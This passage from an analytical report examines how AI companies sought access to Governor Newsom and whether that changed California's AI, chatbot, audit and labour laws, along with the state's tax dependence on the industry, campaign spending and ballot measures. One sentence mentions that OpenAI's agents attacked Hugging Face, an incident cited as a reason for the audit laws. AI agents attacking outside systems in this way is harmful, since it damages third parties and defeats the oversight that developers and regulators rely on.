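Newsom has a more direct role in behested payments, donations a company makes to a charity or other cause at an official's request. California does not cap these payments, but officials must disclose large ones. In 2025 Meta made 34 of them, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. CalMatters did not say how much of that Newsom requested. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said the payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". Google made one payment of $10,000 at Wiener's request while he was writing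 SB 53.

A behested payment can't fund a campaign, but it lets a company do the governor a larger favor than contribution limits would allow. Sean McMorris of the open-government advocacy group Common Cause California argued that wealthy interests are "to some degree, buying influence" even when they lose a vote.

Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, has a less direct link. His venture capital firm, SV Angel, joined Meta and Google in funding a political committee called California Leads. That connects him to state politics but not to Newsom's office.

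### The governors' meeting in Phoenix

In early December 2025 the Democratic Governors Association, which works to elect Democratic governors, held its annual meeting at a luxury hotel in Phoenix. The meeting was closed to the public, but Moore and Shaw obtained the attendee list. Newsom attended, along with several other possible presidential candidates.

OpenAI sent Chan Park, its head of policy for the United States and Canada, who had also met with Bonta's office that year. Meta sent Pasquil Rogers and a Texas lobbyist. Google and its sister company Waymo each sent two people, Microsoft sent three and Amazon sent five. Moore and Shaw did not mention anyone from Anthropic or Nvidia.

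The attendee list cannot show who spoke to whom. The meeting took place shortly before Trump signed an order against state AI laws, while OpenAI, Meta and Waymo were lobbying for federal rules to override the states. Moore and Shaw criticized the Democratic governors for staying mostly silent. But when Trump signed the order on 11 December, Newsom attacked it as corrupt. In the same statement, he praised California's partnerships with Nvidia and Google.

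### Partnerships and councils

Google's clearest link to Newsom is one of those partnerships. On 7 August 2025, at Google's San Francisco offices, he announced AI training programs with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft. About 30 AI bills were then moving through the Legislature, according to KQED's *Newsom’s Tightrope Walk Between AI Regulation and Silicon Valley Cash*. Nvidia's ties to Newsom are weaker. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped California in October 2025 when he helped persuade Trump to call off a planned immigration operation in San Francisco, but his conversation was with Trump rather than Newsom.

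Anthropic has the largest known deal. In June 2026 the state agreed to let its agencies use Claude at half price, with free staff training and help from Anthropic's developers. Cities and counties get the same discount. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude for customer service, and the Office of Emergency Services uses it to find and fix security flaws in state code, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026).

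The Office of Emergency Services also receives the incident reports that Anthropic must file under SB 53. Nick Maduros, whose Government Operations Agency will credential AI auditors, praised Claude in the announcement. Neither fact shows favoritism, but officials now work with a company they also oversee, and an agency that depends on a product may be slower to confront its maker. Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) describes the same tension in other states, where politicians trying to rein in technology companies increasingly rely on their products.

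Newsom's advisory bodies give companies a less direct route. The California Innovation Council, which he launched in December 2025, has no member from an AI developer. Its members include Angie Wei, Newsom's former legislative affairs secretary, an official of the California Chamber of Commerce, and Butler. *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (Governor of California, 2025) identified Butler only as a former US senator. If the summary of Politico's story is right, she had been advising OpenAI four months before the launch. The governor's office should have disclosed that work if it was still going on.

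By late 2026 the governor's office was also courting the industry's critics. The four experts Newsom chose that September to advise on AI safety came from outside the AI companies. In November his office published *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), which included praise for the experts' recommendations from LawAI and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI policy, and from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. This suggests that these groups had a better hearing than a year before, though public praise doesn't show that they met privately with the governor's office.

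### Does access follow party?

Party and personal ties are hard to separate, because Newsom built his career in San Francisco, where nearly everyone in politics is a Democrat. He was the city's mayor in the 2000s and has long been close to its technology leaders, according to CalMatters (2025). Ragone's ties to Newsom date from those years, and Kinney met Newsom in 2002, when Newsom was a city supervisor.

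Party loyalty alone does not explain who gets access to Newsom. In June 2025 he had a scheduled meeting with the Reyes Beverage Group, a Chicago company whose owners are active Republican donors. They had also given at least $199,000 to Newsom and his causes since 2021. In October, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, suggested that Trump send the National Guard to San Francisco, yet two Salesforce employees were on the list for the governors' meeting weeks later. In December, Newsom played down the technology industry's move toward Trump, calling it "fiduciary" because executives have a duty to their shareholders.

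Anthropic's size and location, rather than old ties or donations, probably explain its call. California's budget relies on the technology industry's gains, so any governor has a reason to take a call from one of the state's biggest AI companies. In June 2025 Anthropic had no known former Newsom aide on its staff, and its large gifts to the state party came more than a year later.

Elon Musk is the main exception. No public record shows a channel between xAI and Newsom's office, and Newsom publicly urged Bonta to investigate the company over Grok. But Musk broke with the state as well as with the Democrats, so his case does not show that Republican donors generally lose access.

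AI companies seem to hire people with ties to whoever is in power. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company hired people with ties to both parties for its work with the states, including the daughter of Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. Anthropic put an official from Trump's first term on its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.

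Former Newsom aides will be less useful to OpenAI in Sacramento after he leaves office on 4 January 2027, though they could matter again if Newsom runs for president. Becerra served in President Biden's cabinet. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, more than at any other AI company it tracks. Any of them who worked with Becerra may soon be more useful to the company than someone who worked for Newsom.

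## Did access to the governor change the laws?

Access to Newsom may have helped AI companies change details of California's laws, but the public record does not show that access decided whether any bill became law. The best evidence concerns a 2026 law on children and chatbots. Lawmakers narrowed families' right to sue the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly tried to reach Newsom. OpenAI was also negotiating with the legislators who wrote the bill, so it may not have needed the governor's help.

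### What would count as evidence

A company has influenced a law if the law would have been different without the company's efforts. Nobody can observe that directly, but three facts together would make it likely:

- the company asked for a specific change, and the request is on record
- the bill or the governor's decision then changed in that way
- no other explanation fits better

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because companies ask for many things and lawmakers would have done some of them anyway. Failed requests therefore matter as much as successful ones in judging whether access changed the laws.

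The test can also miss influence. A lawmaker who expects a veto may write a mild bill from the start, giving companies what they want before they ask for it.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

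OpenAI had already agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models, and the week before, it had announced that it would sign the European code. If Newsom and lawmakers had granted OpenAI's request in full, SB 53 would have added almost nothing to the company's existing commitments.

Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that need secret information and national security expertise that a state lacks. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers from burdensome rules. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which builders often blame for delays.

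Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later, and it gave OpenAI little of this. The law lets a federal standard replace the state's only for incident reports, and signing the European code doesn't exempt a developer from any of the law's requirements.

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which fits Lehane's request about smaller developers. But Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had his own reason to spare startups, because opponents had attacked SB 1047 as a threat to them.

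Industry lobbying may have weakened SB 53 in other ways, as Winshell reported. Lehane did not ask in this letter for the main cuts, such as the loss of independent audits, though companies could have asked for them privately. The letter is better evidence of the limits of access, since OpenAI made its main request directly to the governor and did not get it.

### The 2025 chatbot bills

In 2025 the Legislature sent Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to keep a protocol for responding to users who talk about suicide, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

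Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have gone much further by barring companies from offering minors chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Lawmakers had already narrowed the bill. The original version would also have restricted social scoring and some uses of facial recognition on children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

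On 13 October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and, hours later, vetoed AB 1064. Tech groups had publicly asked for the veto. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the bill's "overly broad" language and to letting families sue, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

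Newsom's stated reason for the veto resembled Stokes's first objection. According to Newsday, he wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, titled its response *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) also attributes the veto to industry opposition. It names two trade groups that lobbied against the bill, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, but this does not prove that their lobbying caused the veto.

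The wording of AB 1064 offers a simpler explanation for its veto. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot that generates new text will never say something harmful, so the safest way to comply would have been to bar minors. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, announced a ban on users under 18 later that month, though no law required it.

Newsom also did not accept Stokes's other objection. The same day, he signed SB 243, which lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If he had simply been doing what the industry wanted, he would probably have objected to that provision too.

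### SB 1119

In his veto message, Newsom promised to help develop a children's chatbot bill in 2026, and he came under pressure to keep that promise. The day after the veto, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office attacked OpenAI over the announcement in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). By December, child safety groups were pressing Newsom to support much stronger rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025).

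OpenAI first shaped the new rules through a ballot measure, months before Altman reportedly tried to reach Newsom. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had each proposed a measure, and in January 2026 they jointly backed the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have required parental controls, warnings to parents about self-harm and independent audits. Other child safety groups objected to bypassing the Legislature, and the sponsors dropped the measure. But lawmakers built SB 1119 on its framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

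Ann O'Leary, Newsom's former chief of staff, then negotiated for OpenAI with the bill's authors, Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it makes the company's role look ordinary.

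Altman tried to speak with Newsom in the last week of August, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two men did not speak directly that week. This does not rule out that Altman or O'Leary spoke to Newsom's staff. On Friday 28 August, lawmakers amended the bill, narrowing when families could sue. Both houses had approved it by the following Monday.

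The table compares the bill as of 25 June with the law Newsom signed on 10 September, using the text from *SB 1119* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service. The lawsuit changes match Politico's account of the August amendments. Lawmakers made the other changes at some point during the summer.

| Provision | Bill in June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What families can sue over | Any violation that causes actual harm | Breaches of five specific duties to child users |
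| Emotional harm | Any actual harm | Only serious emotional distress |
| Financial harm | Any actual harm | Only losses above $1,000 |
| Punitive damages | Listed | Not listed |
| Chatbot's memory of past conversations | Off unless a parent consents | Off by default, with looser rules for ages 16 and 17 |
| Response to a serious risk of self-harm | Alert a linked parent within 12 hours | Alert a linked parent promptly or connect the child to a crisis line |
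| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first by 2029 |

Families kept the most important right to sue. The five duties include having a crisis protocol and taking reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, so parents in a case like that of Adam Raine, the California teenager whose death inspired the law, could still sue under it. They could also bring an ordinary wrongful death suit, because the law leaves other claims intact. But families can no longer use this law to sue a company for skipping a risk assessment or selling a child's data. SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties to minors, so families lose the $1,000 minimum award for breaches of those duties.

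These changes benefit companies by limiting the number of lawsuits over breaches that caused little harm, and they fit the industry's known dislike of private lawsuits. But OpenAI made no published request for them. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI's letter to Newsom dated 28 August, O'Leary strongly supported the bill and did not mention lawsuits. She praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which suggests that OpenAI had argued for looser memory rules. She wrote on the day of the amendments, so the letter reads more like approval of a finished deal than a request for one.

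The timing of the amendments also has an innocent explanation. The state constitution requires lawmakers to publish a bill's final text for 72 hours before they vote on it, and the session ended on 31 August. Any dispute over the wording therefore had to end by about 28 August, whether or not Altman called anyone. Wicks said the authors had "negotiated for months with stakeholders", according to a press release from Padilla's office. Lawmakers also commonly weaken a bill's penalties so that opponents will accept it.

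Newsom may still have influenced the final version without saying anything. He had vetoed Bauer-Kahan's bill the year before, which gave her a strong reason to write one he would sign, even though the Senate's 39 to 0 vote was in theory more than enough to override a veto there. A company that knew what Newsom's staff would accept could have used that knowledge in its talks with her.

Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, obtained the clearest concession. Companies that bar children are exempt from most of the law's duties, but they must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it. Forlini therefore overstates the concession in saying that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law. The exemption also makes sense without any lobbying, since a company with no child users doesn't need a one-hour limit on children's chat sessions. As far as anyone has reported,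 Anthropic won the exemption from the bill's authors, not from Newsom.

### The audit laws

Anthropic backed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditing, in August 2026. OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them.

Anthropic's support meets the first two conditions of the test, because it asked for the bills to become law and they did. It fails the third, because Newsom had other reasons to sign. His own working group had recommended outside checks on AI companies in 2025, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before he signed. The laws were also easy to accept, because audits stayed voluntary. OpenAI's endorsement presumably came too late to affect Newsom's decision.

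Lawmakers dropped from SB 813 a legal presumption that could have protected audited developers in court, which counts against the idea that companies wrote the bill to suit themselves. Newsom also signed AB 1405, although the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a request to keep audits voluntary, though a skeptic could call that outcome the companies' real victory. OpenAI also endorsed two laws that require audits, Illinois's frontier AI law and SB 1119. Its position on California's audit laws therefore looks more like acceptance of a growing trend than a successful campaign against it.

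### Automated decisions at work

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill to restrict employers' use of automated systems to manage workers. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools, and he wanted to see how new privacy regulations worked first. Business groups had opposed the bill.

A year later, Newsom signed a similar bill over the same kind of opposition. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Mondaq (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and the Chamber led the opposition, arguing that "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make it hard for employers to comply. The industry had made a similar complaint about AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed.

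Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September, the last possible day, along with three other union-backed bills on workplace technology. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, called them first-in-the-nation protections in a statement that the governor published. But unions did not get everything they wanted (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*). Unions also have access to Newsom, whose calendars show meetings with national unions, so SB 947 may be an example of their influence.

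These bills are weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic than the other bills are. Employers that use AI tools had the most to lose, and the known opposition came from business groups, not frontier developers.

### Weighing the explanations

| Bills | Request on record | Change that followed | Newsom's act | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | OpenAI asked that federal and European frameworks satisfy state law | A federal option for incident reports only | Signed | Wiener's own wish to avoid duplicate reports |
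| AB 1064 (2025) | A trade group asked for a veto | None after it passed | Vetoed, after signing the milder SB 243 | The bill might have led companies to ban minors |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Altman reportedly sought a talk with Newsom; the content is unknown | Lawmakers narrowed families' right to sue | Signed | Months of bargaining between companies and the authors |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Anthropic supported both | None linked to its support | Signed | The Hugging Face attack and the 2025 working group |
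| SB 7 (2025) and SB 947 (2026) | Business groups opposed both | Lawmakers tried again with a new bill | Vetoed SB 7, signed SB 947 | Union pressure and changing public opinion |

Newsom's long closeness to the technology industry explains the 2025 vetoes well. If he already thought that broad rules would harm a successful industry, nobody had to persuade him to veto the bills that October. His 2026 vetoes fit the same pattern. Mondaq reported that he rejected three more AI and privacy bills, including one on AI in psychotherapy, partly because he found them too broad or too hard to carry out. But this explanation partly overlaps with access, because years of friendly contact with technology companies may have helped form his view of what counts as too broad. Testing one bill at a time cannot detect that influence.

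Newsom's presidential ambition alone cannot explain his change of direction in 2026, because he was already a likely candidate when he vetoed AB 1064 and SB 7. The change in voters' opinions is a better explanation. In an NBC poll cited by The Signal, 56% of voters in the 2026 midterm elections said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats spent more than $100 million on ads accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies. The poll came after Newsom signed the bills, but the concern it measured had been growing for months. A candidate who wanted Democratic votes in 2028 had more reason to sign such bills than he had a year earlier.

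The summer's security incidents help explain the audit laws but not much else. SB 1119 had passed the Senate unanimously before the Hugging Face attack, and SB 947 concerns employers rather than hacking. The strongest alternative explanation for the details of SB 1119 is bargaining among lawmakers, companies and advocates, which went on for months, while Altman's outreach took place in the final week.

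SB 1119 is therefore the strongest evidence of influence, though the influence was mostly over the bill's authors. AB 1064 is some evidence, because Newsom's reason for vetoing it matched the industry's, but it was also a good reason. SB 53 is weak evidence, because OpenAI got only a small part of what it wanted. The audit laws provide little evidence either way.

SB 947 and AB 1709 both count against the claim that businesses could rely on Newsom to veto rules they disliked. AB 1709, which he signed on the same day as SB 1119, bars social media companies from offering addictive features, such as autoplay, to users under 16. Meta, which spends heavily on state lobbying, criticized the bill's limits on personalized feeds, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. Trade groups also opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills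 that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

OpenAI's change in strategy also suggests that its access to the governor had limits. In 2025 it supported the idea of a national approach in place of state AI laws. By 2026 it was negotiating over state laws, and O'Leary said she was happy to support SB 1119. OpenAI would have had less reason to change its strategy if it could have counted on the governor to stop bills.

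### Records that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be the amendments that companies proposed to the legislators who wrote SB 1119 in August 2026, with the senders' names and dates. If OpenAI proposed the limits on family lawsuits and Newsom's staff then pressed the legislators to accept them, that would be strong evidence of influence through the governor. If the legislators had offered the limits weeks earlier to win over the Chamber, Altman's outreach would hardly matter. Staff calendars and messages from that week would show whether OpenAI reached Newsom's office.

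Outsiders may not be able to get these documents, because California's public records laws exempt correspondence to and from the governor's office and individual lawmakers. The public can read Lehane's and O'Leary's letters because OpenAI chose to publish them, and a company is unlikely to publish a request that would embarrass it.

When Newsom leaves office, he must transfer his records to the State Archives. He can restrict access to many of them for 50 years or until his death, whichever is later, but he cannot restrict the files on bills that reached his desk. Such files often include agencies' advice to sign or veto a bill and letters from groups on both sides, though they may not record phone calls. The file on AB 1064 could show whether state agencies warned of a ban on minors' use before the industry did. The file on SB 53 could show who suggested the federal option for incident reports.

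## What pressure can the companies put on the state?

AI companies can threaten to leave California, spend money on its elections and sue over its laws. The strongest pressure is the state's dependence on income tax from people who own technology shares, which makes officials wary of harming the industry even when no company asks for anything. A threat to move a headquarters is weaker, because most of the engineers and customers would stay. Technology money helped elect at least nine legislators in 2026. xAI's suit has so far failed to block a state disclosure law.

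### Threats to leave

In September 2025, while Attorney General Rob Bonta was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's executives had discussed moving out of California. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The company had also argued for months that it was central to the state's economy. Asianet Newsable, summarizing a later Journal report, called this argument a subtle hint that California would lose jobs and investment if OpenAI left.

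Sam Altman gave up the threat in a call with Bonta in mid-October. He reportedly said he wanted OpenAI to be based in California and would not leave or sue the state if Bonta blocked the restructuring. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also called Bonta about keeping the company in the city. Bonta had been ready to sue, according to the same report, but settled instead.

Altman may have promised to keep OpenAI in California because he could not have carried out the threat to leave. Investors had set deadlines for the restructuring, and a sudden move would not have ended Bonta's authority over charitable assets already in the state. The talk of leaving may still have helped OpenAI. Bonta counted the commitment to stay among the concessions he had won, so he may have given up something for a promise that required little of the company. The memorandum also lets OpenAI leave later if it gives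 21 days' notice and its directors can justify the move.

A full move would hurt a company that depends on a small number of researchers. California voids most noncompete agreements, so a researcher who did not want to live in Austin could join Anthropic or Google without leaving the Bay Area. The company would also be farther from Stanford and Berkeley, where many AI researchers train and companies find collaborators.

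Other companies have moved their headquarters out of California, though, including Oracle, Palantir and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, according to Fox Business' *California voters reject a tax-the-rich ballot measure in midterm elections* (2022). Elon Musk, who left for Texas, complained of "overregulation, overlitigation, overtaxation" in California. He moved Tesla's headquarters to Austin in 2021, but in February 2023 he appeared with Governor Gavin Newsom to announce that Tesla would put its global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. That year he also founded xAI, which set up its main office in the same city.

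OpenAI could move its executives out of California and keep its engineers there, as Tesla did. California would lose little tax revenue, because it taxes income from work done in the state, wherever the employer has its headquarters. It also taxes corporations according to the share of their sales made in California. OpenAI would escape few of the state's powers, because California's AI laws apply to products that Californians use.

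A rich shareholder can leave California more easily than a company can. The state generally taxes the profit on a share sale only if the seller lives there, so a founder who moves to Nevada before selling can avoid the tax.

### The state budget

Personal income tax is California's largest source of revenue, and the richest 1% of residents pay nearly half of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). Their income rises and falls with the stock market.

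Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office has estimated that withholding on employees' stock pay at 12 technology companies, including Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta, made up about 10% of all state income tax withholding in 2025. Three years earlier the share was just over 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026). The estimate leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held, and the tax that employees pay if they later sell their shares at a profit. It includes some companies that do not depend on AI, such as PayPal.

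The office's annual forecast, published on 18 November 2026, shows how exposed the budget is. Riquelmy reported in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting* that revenue was running $11 billion above the June estimate, but that about $13 billion in required spending used up the gain. The table gives the forecast deficits with and without a stock market crash in 2027. Fiscal years begin on 1 July.

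| Fiscal year | Deficit without a crash | Deficit after a crash in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | $2 billion | No figure reported |
| 2028–29 | About $15 billion | About $35 billion |
| 2030–31 | Almost $20 billion | About $35 billion |

In May, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) compared the market to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and warned that a similar bust could cost the state $100 billion in revenue. Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, later said the market was in "classical speculative bubble territory", according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). The state has little room to absorb a crash because it already owes nearly $30 billion that it borrowed to cover past shortfalls.

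Petek said that closing even a $15 billion gap would mean ending essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, including health coverage for undocumented adults. The alternative would be a new tax that raised more than the existing surcharge on top earners, which voters made permanent in November through Proposition 3. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had signaled he was open to new taxes, including one on the wealthy.

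Newsom's finance department is less worried. Its spokesperson, H.D. Palmer, pointed to the surge in revenue and to Proposition 2, another November measure, which lets the state save up to 20% of its general tax revenue instead of 10%. The analyst's forecasts have been too pessimistic before. A year earlier, the office expected later deficits of nearly $30 billion a year, and Petek credited the Legislature with reducing them.

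Newer AI companies could soon bring in much more tax revenue. The Signal reported that Anthropic's valuation briefly reached $2 trillion this fall and that its insiders were growing rich from selling shares. No official forecast appears to estimate the tax on OpenAI and Anthropic shares alone, but if Californians sold 1% of Anthropic at that valuation, they would receive $20 billion. If nearly all of that were profit taxed at the top rate of 13.3%, the state would collect up to $2.7 billion, more than the whole deficit forecast for 2027–28. State rules would direct part of the money to schools and reserves.

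This dependence works through officials' own caution. No company can use it as a direct threat, because none controls the stock market. Newsom's advisers have proposed letting the state shut down a dangerous model and cap the computing power that AI systems use for AI research. Either step could reduce a developer's value, and therefore the tax on its employees' shares. Disclosure rules carry much less of that risk, so a governor short of money has a reason to prefer them.

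### The billionaire tax

Proposition 40, a November 2026 ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. A health care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed it to make up for federal cuts to health spending. Supporters estimated that it would raise $100 billion over five years from roughly 200 to 250 people. Because the tax would have applied to assets rather than income, a founder with $20 billion in shares could have owed $1 billion without selling any.

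Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that technology and business leaders threatened to move their homes, and even their companies, out of state if the measure passed. At least one of them, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, had already moved his residence to Nevada in late 2025, before the 1 January 2026 date that determined who would owe the tax. Google's headquarters stayed in Mountain View.

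Brin still gave $102 million to Building a Better California, the main committee against the measure. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave more than $40 million, the investor John Doerr $40 million, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe $33 million, according to Ynet's *The ‘Avengers’ won* (2026). In all, about 80 donors gave more than $333 million, and opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by about ten to one.

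Newsom was on the donors' side. He said he preferred a national tax on billionaires and objected that a single advocacy group had written the measure on its own terms. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but his office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed. He then helped build a coalition against it that included the largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates, according to the Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*. The state Democratic Party endorsed the tax in August anyway, but Becerra opposed it.

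Newsom's record suggests that the donors did not have to persuade him. He has long argued that the state loses money when rich taxpayers leave. In 2022 he campaigned against Proposition 30, which would have raised income tax on people earning more than $2 million to pay for electric cars and wildfire prevention. That put him at odds with a San Francisco technology company, the ride-hailing firm Lyft, which had given the measure at least $45 million.

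About 52% of voters rejected Proposition 40, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it. The union has said it may try again in 2028. Until then, California can tax AI fortunes mainly when their owners receive income or sell shares, so its revenue will continue to rise and fall with the market.

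### Campaign money

Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races in 2026, mostly to help moderate Democrats beat rivals with union support. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) describes three committees, all of which spent independently of the candidates they backed:

- Grow California spent $24 million, mainly from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper.
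- California Leads spent $17 million, mostly from Meta and Google.
- Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which Meta funds to elect candidates open to "AI innovation", spent $2.6 million.

Grow California's money can't simply be counted as AI industry money, since Larsen has said the state should stop building data centers until it has more AI regulation. Spending clearly linked to large AI developers therefore came to about $20 million.

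| Race | Candidate with technology money | Outside spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly District 67, Orange and Los Angeles counties | Mark Pulido, Democrat | $9.2 million before the primary, mostly from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen | Won |
| Senate District 26, Los Angeles | Sara Hernandez, Democrat | $9 million, including $4.6 million from Grow California | Won |
| State Senate | Scott Sakakihara, Democrat | Most of the $2.6 million from Meta's own committee | Won |
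| Assembly District 12, Marin and Sonoma counties | Eric Lucan | Millions from Grow California against his opponent | Trailing on 10 November |
| State Senate | Tony Strickland, Republican incumbent | Support from California Leads | Lost |

Pulido's race is the best evidence that the money mattered. His main Democratic rival, the labor leader Ada Briceño, had the state party's endorsement and said her internal polls showed her well ahead of him before the spending began. She did not advance from the primary, in which only the top two candidates move on, whatever their party. In the Assembly District 12 race, the spending may have backfired. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State, said it made Lucan's progressive opponent better known, and that voters' dislike of technology money hurt Lucan even though he disavowed it.

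Two national groups with AI money played a smaller part in these races, if any. The venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a super PAC. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. Both groups have concentrated on Congress, and neither appears in the Los Angeles Times' account of the statehouse spending.

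At least nine of the new Legislature's 120 members will be Democrats whom the technology committees backed. Eight are new, so nobody knows how they will vote, and a few have promised to put guardrails on AI, according to KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026). Nine members cannot stop an ordinary bill that most Democrats support. They could matter more to an urgency bill, because it needs 54 Assembly votes and SB 53 passed with only 45.

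The money may also influence legislators who didn't face it this year. California Leads has said it will keep spending in 2028, and any member who plans to run then has seen what happened to Briceño. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at UC Riverside, said that "one billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes" and expects donors to be a big factor but not the only one.

### Ballot measures

A company with enough money can also bypass the Legislature and the governor by putting its own law to voters. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which largely exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

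After Newsom vetoed a bill to put new limits on children's use of chatbots, Common Sense Media proposed a similar ballot measure. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a measure that largely repeated existing law. Under both texts, the measure with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have canceled the stricter one even if voters approved both. Critics called OpenAI's measure manipulative, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

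OpenAI and Common Sense merged their measures in January 2026. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on students' smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. It kept age checks and independent audits, and OpenAI reportedly promised at least $10 million for the campaign. OpenAI therefore won concessions just by filing a rival measure.

The combined measure would have needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot according to CalMatters, or about 875,000 according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. The higher number is probably right, because the measure would have amended the state constitution, which requires signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, compared with 5% for an ordinary law. State senator Steve Padilla welcomed the agreement but wanted lawmakers to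 handle the issue. The sponsors later dropped the measure, and lawmakers used it as the basis for SB 1119.

OpenAI has also pressured people who proposed measures it opposed. Alexander Oldham, an East Bay man with no campaign experience, filed two ballot measures that would have created state watchdogs for AI companies. OpenAI found that his stepsister was a senior Anthropic employee and asked the state's campaign finance regulator to investigate. In February 2026 Oldham withdrew both measures, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026).

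OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who was behind the proposals, since a rival could have used Oldham as a front. But Oldham said he and his stepsister weren't close, and Anthropic said it opposed his measures. He had never planned a serious campaign, so the measures would almost certainly have failed even if OpenAI hadn't complained.

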